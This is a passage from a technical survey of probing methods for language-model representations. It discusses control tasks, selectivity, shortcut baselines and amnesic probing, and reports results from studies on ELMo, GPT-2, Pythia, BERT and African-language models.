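On this view, the difference in control accuracy shows only that word identity was harder for the probe to extract from layer 2, which is all Hewitt and Liang claim. Pimentel and colleagues themselves note that recovering the word type from a vector might be arbitrarily hard in practice.

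Codelength gives the opposite ranking to selectivity. In Voita and Titov's ELMo experiment, the real tags had a shorter code with layer 1 than with layer 2, which suggests that layer 1 makes tagging easier to learn. However, the random labels also had a longer code with layer 2, so subtracting the real tags' codelength from the random labels' codelength would favour layer 2, as selectivity does. The rankings therefore conflict because selectivity subtracts a control score, not because it uses accuracy instead of bits.

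ELMo's layer 1 is slightly better for building a tagger, while layer 2 is better for a researcher who wants a tagging score that depends less on memorised words. Neither result establishes which layer represents part of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang also leave that question open.

### Control accuracy on a random GPT-2

Hewitt and Liang's explanation depends on control accuracy changing with the representation. Yet they also write that only the probe can learn a control task, which readers could take to mean that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that reading on GPT-2, a decoder-only transformer with 12 layers and 117 million parameters.

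They compared three ways of reading part-of-speech tags from the model:

- logistic regression, a linear probe, on the last layer
- an MLP on a weighted mixture of all 12 layers, with the weights learned during training
- a prompt consisting of the sentence, a separator and the word to tag, after which the model predicts a special symbol for the tag

The prompting method keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the prompt. This is meant to avoid adding a classifier that could learn the task by itself.

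For the control, Li and colleagues gave each distinct word a random tag. They ran both tasks on the pretrained model and on a version with randomly reset weights. The last column gives the scores from always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Model | Prompting (%) | MLP (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Pretrained | 94.28 | 94.01 | 89.56 | 12.58 |
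| Part-of-speech tagging | Random | 13.14 | 47.89 | 38.84 | 12.58 |
| Control | Pretrained | 74.48 | 69.58 | 48.75 | 6.58 |
| Control | Random | 7.66 | 45.71 | 35.76 | 6.58 |

The two usual checks on a probe give conflicting results for prompting. On the random model, prompting is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. On the pretrained model, however, its selectivity, measured with a control task, is 19.80, against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression, which suggests that it is the most prone to memorising and the least trustworthy of the three.

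Li and colleagues resolve this contradiction by comparing control accuracy on the two models. When the weights are random, control accuracy falls by 66.8 points for prompting, 23.9 for the MLP and 13.0 for logistic regression. It would have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe, so they conclude that it also depends heavily on the representation.

This makes sense because a probe has to recognise a word to produce its random label, and pretraining can make words much easier to recognise. The prompt probably also helps, since it repeats the word just before the model predicts a label.

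Training had the opposite effect on ELMo, where control accuracy was higher on the untrained encoder than on either trained layer. The results probably differ because the two experiments left different parts untrained. ELMo's untrained encoder passed trained word vectors through a random recurrent network. The random GPT-2 had no trained word vectors, and the probes trained on its output made only one pass through the training data. An untrained baseline therefore needs a full description, because "untrained" representations can differ greatly in how easily a probe can identify words from them.

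The table also shows two problems with comparing selectivity. Logistic regression uses the last layer, whereas the MLP can draw on lower layers, where word identity may be easier to find. Part of the 16-point difference in their selectivity may therefore come from the vectors rather than the form of the probe. On the random model, prompting has a selectivity of 5.48 although it has learned almost nothing. The most common real tag is 6.00 points more frequent than the most common control label, which accounts for all of that selectivity.

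### When selectivity can rank representations

Comparing two representations requires the same probe settings, training text, held-out text and control labels for both. Even then, whether selectivity can rank them depends on how the two accuracies differ.

Two representations are easiest to compare when one has both higher linguistic accuracy and lower control accuracy, because accuracy and selectivity then favour the same one. ELMo's layer 1 has both advantages over the untrained encoder in all four rows of the table. Probes memorise single words less well from layer 1, so better memorisation is unlikely to explain its higher linguistic accuracy.

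When two representations give about equal linguistic accuracy, lower control accuracy for one of them shows that word memorisation could explain less of its score. This is roughly the case for layer 2 compared with the untrained encoder in tagging. Lower control accuracy does not show that the property is easier to read from the representation.

When one representation has both higher linguistic accuracy and higher control accuracy than another, as layer 1 does relative to layer 2, their ranking depends on how much a researcher deducts for memorisation. Selectivity deducts one point of linguistic accuracy for every point of control accuracy, and nothing in its definition justifies that rate. With the linear probe, deducting a tenth of a point instead would give both layers a score of 90.08 (97.2 − 7.12 for layer 1 and 96.6 − 6.52 for layer 2).

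Random variation also affects a comparison of two selectivities more than it affects a single accuracy, because the comparison involves four trained probes. If each accuracy varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between the selectivities would have a standard deviation of 0.6. The half-point difference between the layers under the bilinear probe could then easily be due to chance, while the 5.4-point difference under the linear probe would be far too large for chance to explain.

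### Selectivity during a model's training

Comparing snapshots of one model avoids some of these difficulties because the architecture and tokenizer stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes for 12 tasks on 19 snapshots of two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters). They used selectivity to track when each property became readable, and also published the real and control scores separately.

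Control scores changed much less during training than real scores did. For several tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and the classification of names, the selectivity curve was almost the real-score curve shifted down by a constant. This is plausible because even a random network can pass on a word's identity, so the information a control probe needs is available from the first snapshot.

Selectivity added little to this part of Wang and colleagues' study, because subtracting a constant cannot change when a curve rises. They dated each property by the steepest rise in selectivity and compared that date with the first peak in their measure of the model's training signal. In the smaller model, the peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 tasks when they used selectivity and for 10 when they used the real score. In the larger model, the counts were 9 with selectivity and 10 with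 the real score.

Control scores may not always be flat. Li and Subramani found high accuracy but low selectivity in early snapshots of a larger Pythia model, which implies that control accuracy fell as training went on. They used different probes, tasks and texts, and only a control run can show which pattern holds in a new experiment.

The two tasks with negative selectivity at every snapshot are predicting where a word's head is and predicting how deep the word is in the syntax tree. In both tasks, the correct answer for a word can change with the sentence. For example, the head of "office" is two words to the left in "she was running the office", but one word to the right in "the office closed". The control label of "office" is the same in both sentences.

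Selectivity nevertheless rose steadily for both tasks. Since the control scores barely changed, the probes must have improved mainly at predicting the real labels. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't rule out learning, though Wang and colleagues advise caution about the timing of events on such curves.

The oddest results come from five tasks in which the probe predicts a number instead of a category. These numbers are statistics of single tokens or short sequences, such as the logarithm of a token's probability in a reference text. The score is R², which compares the probe's squared error with the error from always predicting the average:

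R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for a probe that does worse than that. For all five tasks, selectivity was higher than the real R², and for some it exceeded 1.

The cause is the way Wang and colleagues split the data. For these tasks, no token or sequence appeared in both the training and test sets, and each had its own random control value, so memorising the training values didn't help the control probe on the test set. Its test predictions were less accurate than predicting the mean every time, which gave it a negative R². Selectivity is the probe's R² on the real task minus its R² on the control task, so a negative control score raises it. For example, the best layer of the larger model had an R² of 0.886 on single-token probabilities at the end of training. With a control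 score of −0.15, its selectivity would be 1.036.

A selectivity above 1 cannot be a share of the variance that the vectors explain. The real R² is the better measure here, because the split already prevents the probe from gaining by memorising whole items. The control score measures only how badly a probe generalises from random values, much like a classification control that gives each example a random label.

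In a separate experiment on subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the vector of the last token before it. As a baseline, they used a lookup based only on that token's identity, which was right 84.7 per cent of the time, against 66.9 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. The probe on the smaller model reached about 93 per cent after roughly 1,000 training steps.

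Every sentence had one to four nouns between subject and verb that differed from the subject in number, as in "the owner of the shops works". A plural noun just before the verb therefore often signals a singular verb, which helps explain the lookup's success. Control accuracy cannot reveal this regularity because the control labels are random. Running a lookup on the real labels measures how well word identity alone predicts them. This baseline does not explain the probe's lead of about eight points.

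### Seven models and six African languages

Comparisons between models introduce differences in vocabulary, training data and architecture. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) compared seven models in six languages. All seven learn by filling in hidden words, as BERT does, and have between 126 and 550 million parameters. XLM-R covers 100 languages. AfroXLMR and Nguni-XLMR are versions of it with further training on African languages, while AfriBERTa and AfroLM were trained on African languages from the start.

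The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 units. The control task followed Hewitt and Liang's design for part-of-speech tagging. When a model split a word into pieces, the probe's input was the vector of the first piece. The table gives selectivity in percentage points at each model's best layer.

| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa | Luganda | isiXhosa | Naija Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
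| XLM-R base | 16.39 | 5.98 | 13.15 | 19.23 | 36.32 | 15.39 |
| XLM-R large | 19.09 | 3.29 | 14.54 | 19.97 | 38.15 | 19.56 |
| AfroXLMR base | 16.73 | 4.22 | 14.40 | 24.18 | 38.48 | 16.28 |
| AfroXLMR large | 21.82 | 7.62 | 16.56 | 26.97 | 42.49 | 22.03 |
| Nguni-XLMR large | 19.09 | 3.60 | 9.76 | 25.67 | 43.13 | 18.92 |
| AfriBERTa | 18.79 | −0.82 | 14.77 | 18.85 | 30.87 | 14.55 |
| AfroLM | 23.64 | 3.37 | 26.55 | 27.98 | 38.92 | 27.28 |

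Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off in the deeper ones and dipped slightly at the end. Aduah and Meyer take this to mean that syntactic information is concentrated in the middle and later layers. Some of the rise may instead come from words becoming harder to tell apart, which was the main reason for the similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B.

The most informative comparison is between XLM-R large and AfroXLMR large, because AfroXLMR large is an adapted version of XLM-R large. The adapted model is more selective in all six languages, by 2.0 to 7.0 points. This is reasonable evidence that the extra training changed how the model represents words, although selectivity alone cannot distinguish better tagging from harder memorisation.

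AfroLM is the most selective model in four languages, and Aduah and Meyer conclude that it encodes a large amount of part-of-speech information. They also trained probes to recognise names and measured each model's gain over a randomly reset version of itself. AfroLM had the smallest gain of all seven models in Swahili, Luganda and Naija Pidgin. Recognising names depends partly on telling individual words apart, so AfroLM's high selectivity could come partly from vectors that make words hard to distinguish. Its control accuracies would help to test this explanation.

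Comparing selectivity across languages is even riskier. Every model has its highest selectivity in isiXhosa, a language that builds long words from many parts, so a given text contains many rare forms. More held-out words will therefore be missing from the training text. This lowers the highest control accuracy a memorising probe can reach and can raise selectivity, just as a smaller training set does.

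Aduah and Meyer attribute the low selectivity for Igbo to the small share of Igbo and related languages in the models' training data. But XLM-R base has a selectivity of 5.98 for Igbo despite having no Igbo in its training data, while AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo, has −0.82. Igbo may instead have fewer unseen words, or tags that are harder to predict, and the selectivity values alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

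For the same reason, positive selectivity does not support the study's broader claim that its results reflect the models' knowledge rather than memorisation by the probe. A probe that memorises everything it can will still have positive selectivity if there are enough unseen words.

### Reporting both accuracies

Researchers should report linguistic accuracy and control accuracy for every representation, and never selectivity alone. A probe with accuracies of 97 and 71 per cent has the same selectivity as one with 80 and 54, but the second gets one in five linguistic labels wrong. With both accuracies, readers can also apply a different deduction for memorisation, or none.

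The same table should also list the share of held-out tokens whose word types don't appear in the training data, and the share of the most common label in each task. Readers can then calculate the highest accuracy a probe could reach by memorising word types, and check whether a difference between corpora or languages comes from the text.

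## Ruling out other shortcuts and testing whether the model uses the property

Besides memorising word types, a probe can exploit neighbouring words or a word's position, and Hewitt and Liang's control task detects neither.

Suppose each vector records only the previous word. In "Soon she was running the office", the vector for "office" contains only "the". A probe can learn from its training labels that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and so tag many tokens correctly. On the control task it does little better than guessing, because the thousands of words that can follow "the" have unrelated random labels. The probe is therefore highly selective, even though the vectors contain no analysis of parts of speech.

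### Neighbouring words

Real vectors contain information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained MLPs with 64 hidden units to identify a nearby word from one token's vector, choosing among 8,282 word types. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The last two rows average the accuracy over the words to the left and right.

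| Word to identify | BERT, best layer | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 | 12.1 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 |

Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses nothing except the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines is enough to reject it. Random control labels and context-free vectors leave out the neighbours. An untrained encoder includes them, but a trained encoder might do better only because it stores them in a form the probe can use more easily.

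Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words were easier to identify from untrained encoders than from trained ones, which counts against that last possibility, at least for recurrent encoders. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's layers with its context-free input layer, so their comparison doesn't settle whether the same holds for BERT.

The hypothesis could also explain some differences between layers. In BERT, the next word was easiest to identify at layer 3 and words two positions away at layer 6. Earlier studies had found that lower layers were best for tagging and middle layers for syntax, and had compared this order to the stages of a traditional language-processing system. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that probes for each task may simply do best at the layer where the words the task depends on are easiest to identify.

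Training the probe on less data does not remove the problem. In dependency labelling, Kunz and Kuhlmann found that probes on BERT's context-free layer were more accurate than probes on layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples, but less accurate with more. They attribute the advantage on small training sets to simple relations, such as the link between "the" and its noun, which a probe learns fastest when words are easy to recognise.

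Even the number of dimensions in the vectors affected such comparisons. ELMo's input layer has 512 dimensions and its layer 1 has 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each input vector to a copy of itself, the input layer overtook layer 1 on training sets of up to 2,048 examples, although the copy adds no information. This is probably because the probe then has two weights for every feature, so each training step changes its predictions about twice as much.

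The broadest form of the context-only hypothesis is almost impossible to reject, because a language model computes every vector from the words of the sentence. A narrower version, that the probe has learned rules about particular words or short distances, can be tested because such a probe should fail on examples where those rules don't work.

### Test items that are harder than the training items

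Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, built such tests for BERT. They trained one probe on easy examples only and, for comparison, another on all the examples, then tested both on the same hard ones. If both do badly, the test items are simply difficult. If only the probe trained on easy examples does badly, it has learned something that does not extend to harder cases.

For tagging, they called a token easy if it had its word's most frequent tag in the training text and hard otherwise. For example, "love" might be easy as a verb and hard as a noun. Every word in the easy set has a single tag, as in a control task, so a lookup table can fit the easy training data perfectly, but it will mislabel every word in the hard set that it saw in training.

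Accuracy on the hard tokens was lower than on an ordinary test by 23 to 42 points after training on easy tokens, depending on the layer, and by 11 to 35 points after training on all tokens. Much of the loss therefore comes from the difficulty of the hard tokens. Accuracy was very low in BERT's first layers and clearly better in higher ones, which suggests that probes on the lowest layers depend most on the word form. The improvement in higher layers could still come from information about neighbouring words.

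For dependency labelling, Kunz and Kuhlmann split the examples by the distance between a word and its head. A probe trained only on adjacent pairs labelled at most 46 per cent of relations correctly when the words were more than four positions apart. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62 per cent, while a probe trained on all distances reached 85 per cent.

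They conclude that this test gives no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. This conclusion is harsh, because some relations, such as the link between two coordinated clauses, rarely hold between adjacent words. A probe that has hardly seen a relation's label in training cannot be expected to predict it. Giving both training sets the same mix of labels would separate this effect from a failure to generalise over distance.

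The results depend heavily on the criterion used to split the examples. Splitting by sentence length changed tagging scores by only one to two points for most layers, since long sentences also contain many easy words. Splitting by how quickly a probe learned each example made scores drop sharply, but Kunz and Kuhlmann could not say which patterns the easy set lacked. They also warn that a probe can fail on a hard split even when the vectors contain the property, because it may have relied on a different feature that was sufficient in training.

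### Nonsense words

Changing the words can also disable a shortcut. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. In these sentences, invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the syntax tree stayed the same. If a probe relies only on syntax, its score should not change.

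The experiments used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and two kinds of probe. The perceptron probe predicts which pairs of words are linked in the syntax tree, and its score is the share of links it finds, ignoring their direction. On nonsense sentences, this score fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined fastText vectors with word positions.

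The structural probe predicts how many links separate two words, and its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances. The most revealing baseline used only word position. For each sentence length, it returned a tree built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 on nonsense sentences, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 that results from linking each word to the next. Position alone can therefore produce much of the apparent success on this task.

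Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and they make no claim about how much syntax the models encode. The language models could also have contributed to the fall in performance, since they were not trained on the invented words and may have represented them badly.

The treatment of split words may have made this worse. When a model divided a word into pieces, the probe received the vector of the first piece. Models probably split invented words often, and an ending such as -s or -ing would then fall in a later piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece cannot reflect that ending. This might partly explain its poor result.

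Sentences with nonsense words still contain other cues, such as "the" and "to", that a probe can use to guess the surrounding structure.

### Fitting the control to a position shortcut

When researchers can name the likely shortcut in advance, they can build a control for it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. The models first wrote out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas then inserted the vector of each token in the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

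A linear probe learned to predict this label from the vector. Tokens early in the chain were more often recovering, so the probe could do well just by working out how far along the chain a token was. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to check for this:

- The origin control gives every position in the chain one random label, which all vectors at that position share.
- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the vectors at the same position.

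To illustrate the effect of each subtraction, suppose there are two positions with 100 vectors each, and 60 are recovering at position 1 but only 20 at position 2. A probe that reads only position, and reads it perfectly, has an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance).

Shuffling within positions leaves the counts of 60 and 20 unchanged, so position predicts the label exactly as well as before. The control probe also scores 0.71, and subtracting its score from the original probe's gives 0. The difference measures how well the probe separates recovering from failed vectors at the same position. Jiang's shuffled control for sequence models, described earlier, works in a similar way.

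For the origin control, suppose the draw labels everything at position 1 "recovering" and everything at position 2 "failed". Position then determines the label, so the control probe scores 1.0, and subtracting that from the real score gives −0.29. This is Hewitt and Liang's control with positions in place of word types. It compares the real score with how well the probe can memorise a label for each position, which can be more than position contributes to the real task.

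The table gives the mean AUROC over the 25 tasks, with selectivity in brackets.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.552 (0.284) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 (0.197) | 0.532 (0.263) |

Position explains little of the probes' success, since they scored barely above chance when it was the only useful cue. One of the 50 probes, Qwen's on a task about judging causes, failed, with an AUROC of 0.524 and selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042. Mehrafarin and Konstas count the 0.042 among their 50 positive within-position results, but it is positive only because the control fell to 0.482, slightly below chance. It is also smaller than the standard deviation of the probe's own score across folds, which was 0.053.

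A probe could use other shortcuts, such as recognising easy questions. Such a probe would still appear selective, because shuffling labels within a position also breaks the link between each label and its question. Measuring AUROC separately within each question would test for this.

### Extracting a property and using it

Even if a probe uses no shortcut, its success shows only that a classifier can extract the property from the vectors, and the language model may never use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this possibility by training models on a task for which the property was useless.

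The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Ravichander and colleagues selected sentence pairs from a large collection in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is the same in every selected pair, so it cannot help a model choose the answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large random sample, then trained probes to predict tense from each model's sentence vectors. They repeated this with pairs in which every subject was singular, and again with pairs in which every direct object was singular.

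The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent encoder that averages its vectors over the sentence. Accuracy on the random sample comes before the slash, and accuracy on the sample with the fixed property comes after it. Always guessing one label would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors (%) | Random initial word vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
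| Number of the subject | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. They could not have done this by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained GloVe vectors, which distinguished tense and number before the model learned the inference task.

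Ravichander and colleagues then used strings of the letters a and b to remove the influence of real language. The model's task was to classify whether two strings began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well when the model's vectors were smaller. A model with spare capacity may therefore encode information that its task does not require.

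These models were small and learned one narrow task. A large language model predicts all kinds of text, so tense and number are probably useful to it somewhere, but a probe cannot show where or how the model uses them.

### Removing a property from the vectors

To test for use, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the model's output. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and co-workers published in 2021, does this by removing a property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It finds what to remove by iterative nullspace projection:

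1. Train a linear probe for the property and take the direction w that it reads, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove this direction from every vector h by replacing h with h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.

Jiang showed that the model's accuracy after step 2 doesn't establish whether the model needs the property, because a model rarely stores a property in only one direction. Many studies stop at that step and conclude that the model needs the property if accuracy falls and doesn't need it otherwise.

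His example is a vector that holds the same value twice, (y, y), with a probe that reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number. The model's accuracy drops sharply if it uses the first number, even though y is still in the vector, and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the model depends on y.

The first step in the remedy is refitting, which means training a new probe on the vectors after the removal. In Jiang's sequence models, the refitted probes regained almost all of their accuracy. For a transformer that tracked bracket depth, accuracy was 100 per cent both before the removal and after refitting. For Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, accuracy on parity (whether the number of ones is odd) went from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent.

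Jiang therefore removed directions one at a time, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. He compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions, because removing many directions harms a model regardless of which ones they are. The last two columns of the table below show the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and model | Refitted probe after removal (%) | Chance (%) | Loss, probe directions (%) | Loss, random directions (%) |
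|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Parity, LSTM (a recurrent network) | 85.9 | 50.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 31.4 | 9.1 | 93.2 | 58.6 |

Removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy on parity by less than 5 per cent, so the property looked unimportant. Jiang concludes from the larger removals that the models do depend on it. The Mamba-2 result supports this well, because the refitted probe is near chance and removing random directions does no harm. The LSTM result does not meet Jiang's own standard, since a newly trained probe still recovers parity with 85.9 per cent accuracy. For bracket depth, removing this many random directions is also destructive. The comparison is clearer with only 32 directions removed, at 82.9 per cent against 3.8.

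The parity results come from the last layer of these models, and parity is the answer they must output. If the output layer is essentially linear, removing every linear trace of parity is almost guaranteed to cause a large drop in accuracy. One Mamba model nevertheless kept its full accuracy after a complete removal, perhaps because it encoded parity non-linearly, which this method cannot detect.

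Removal is harder in larger models. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, even after Jiang removed 256 directions.

The test is less circular for a linguistic property, because a language model predicts words and not parts of speech. But a drop in performance is then harder to interpret, because the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs may also help distinguish one noun from another, and removing random directions does not control for that. Ravichander and colleagues therefore conclude that a model did not need the property for a task if it performs as well after the property is completely removed, but not that it used the property if it performs worse, since the removal may have taken out something else.
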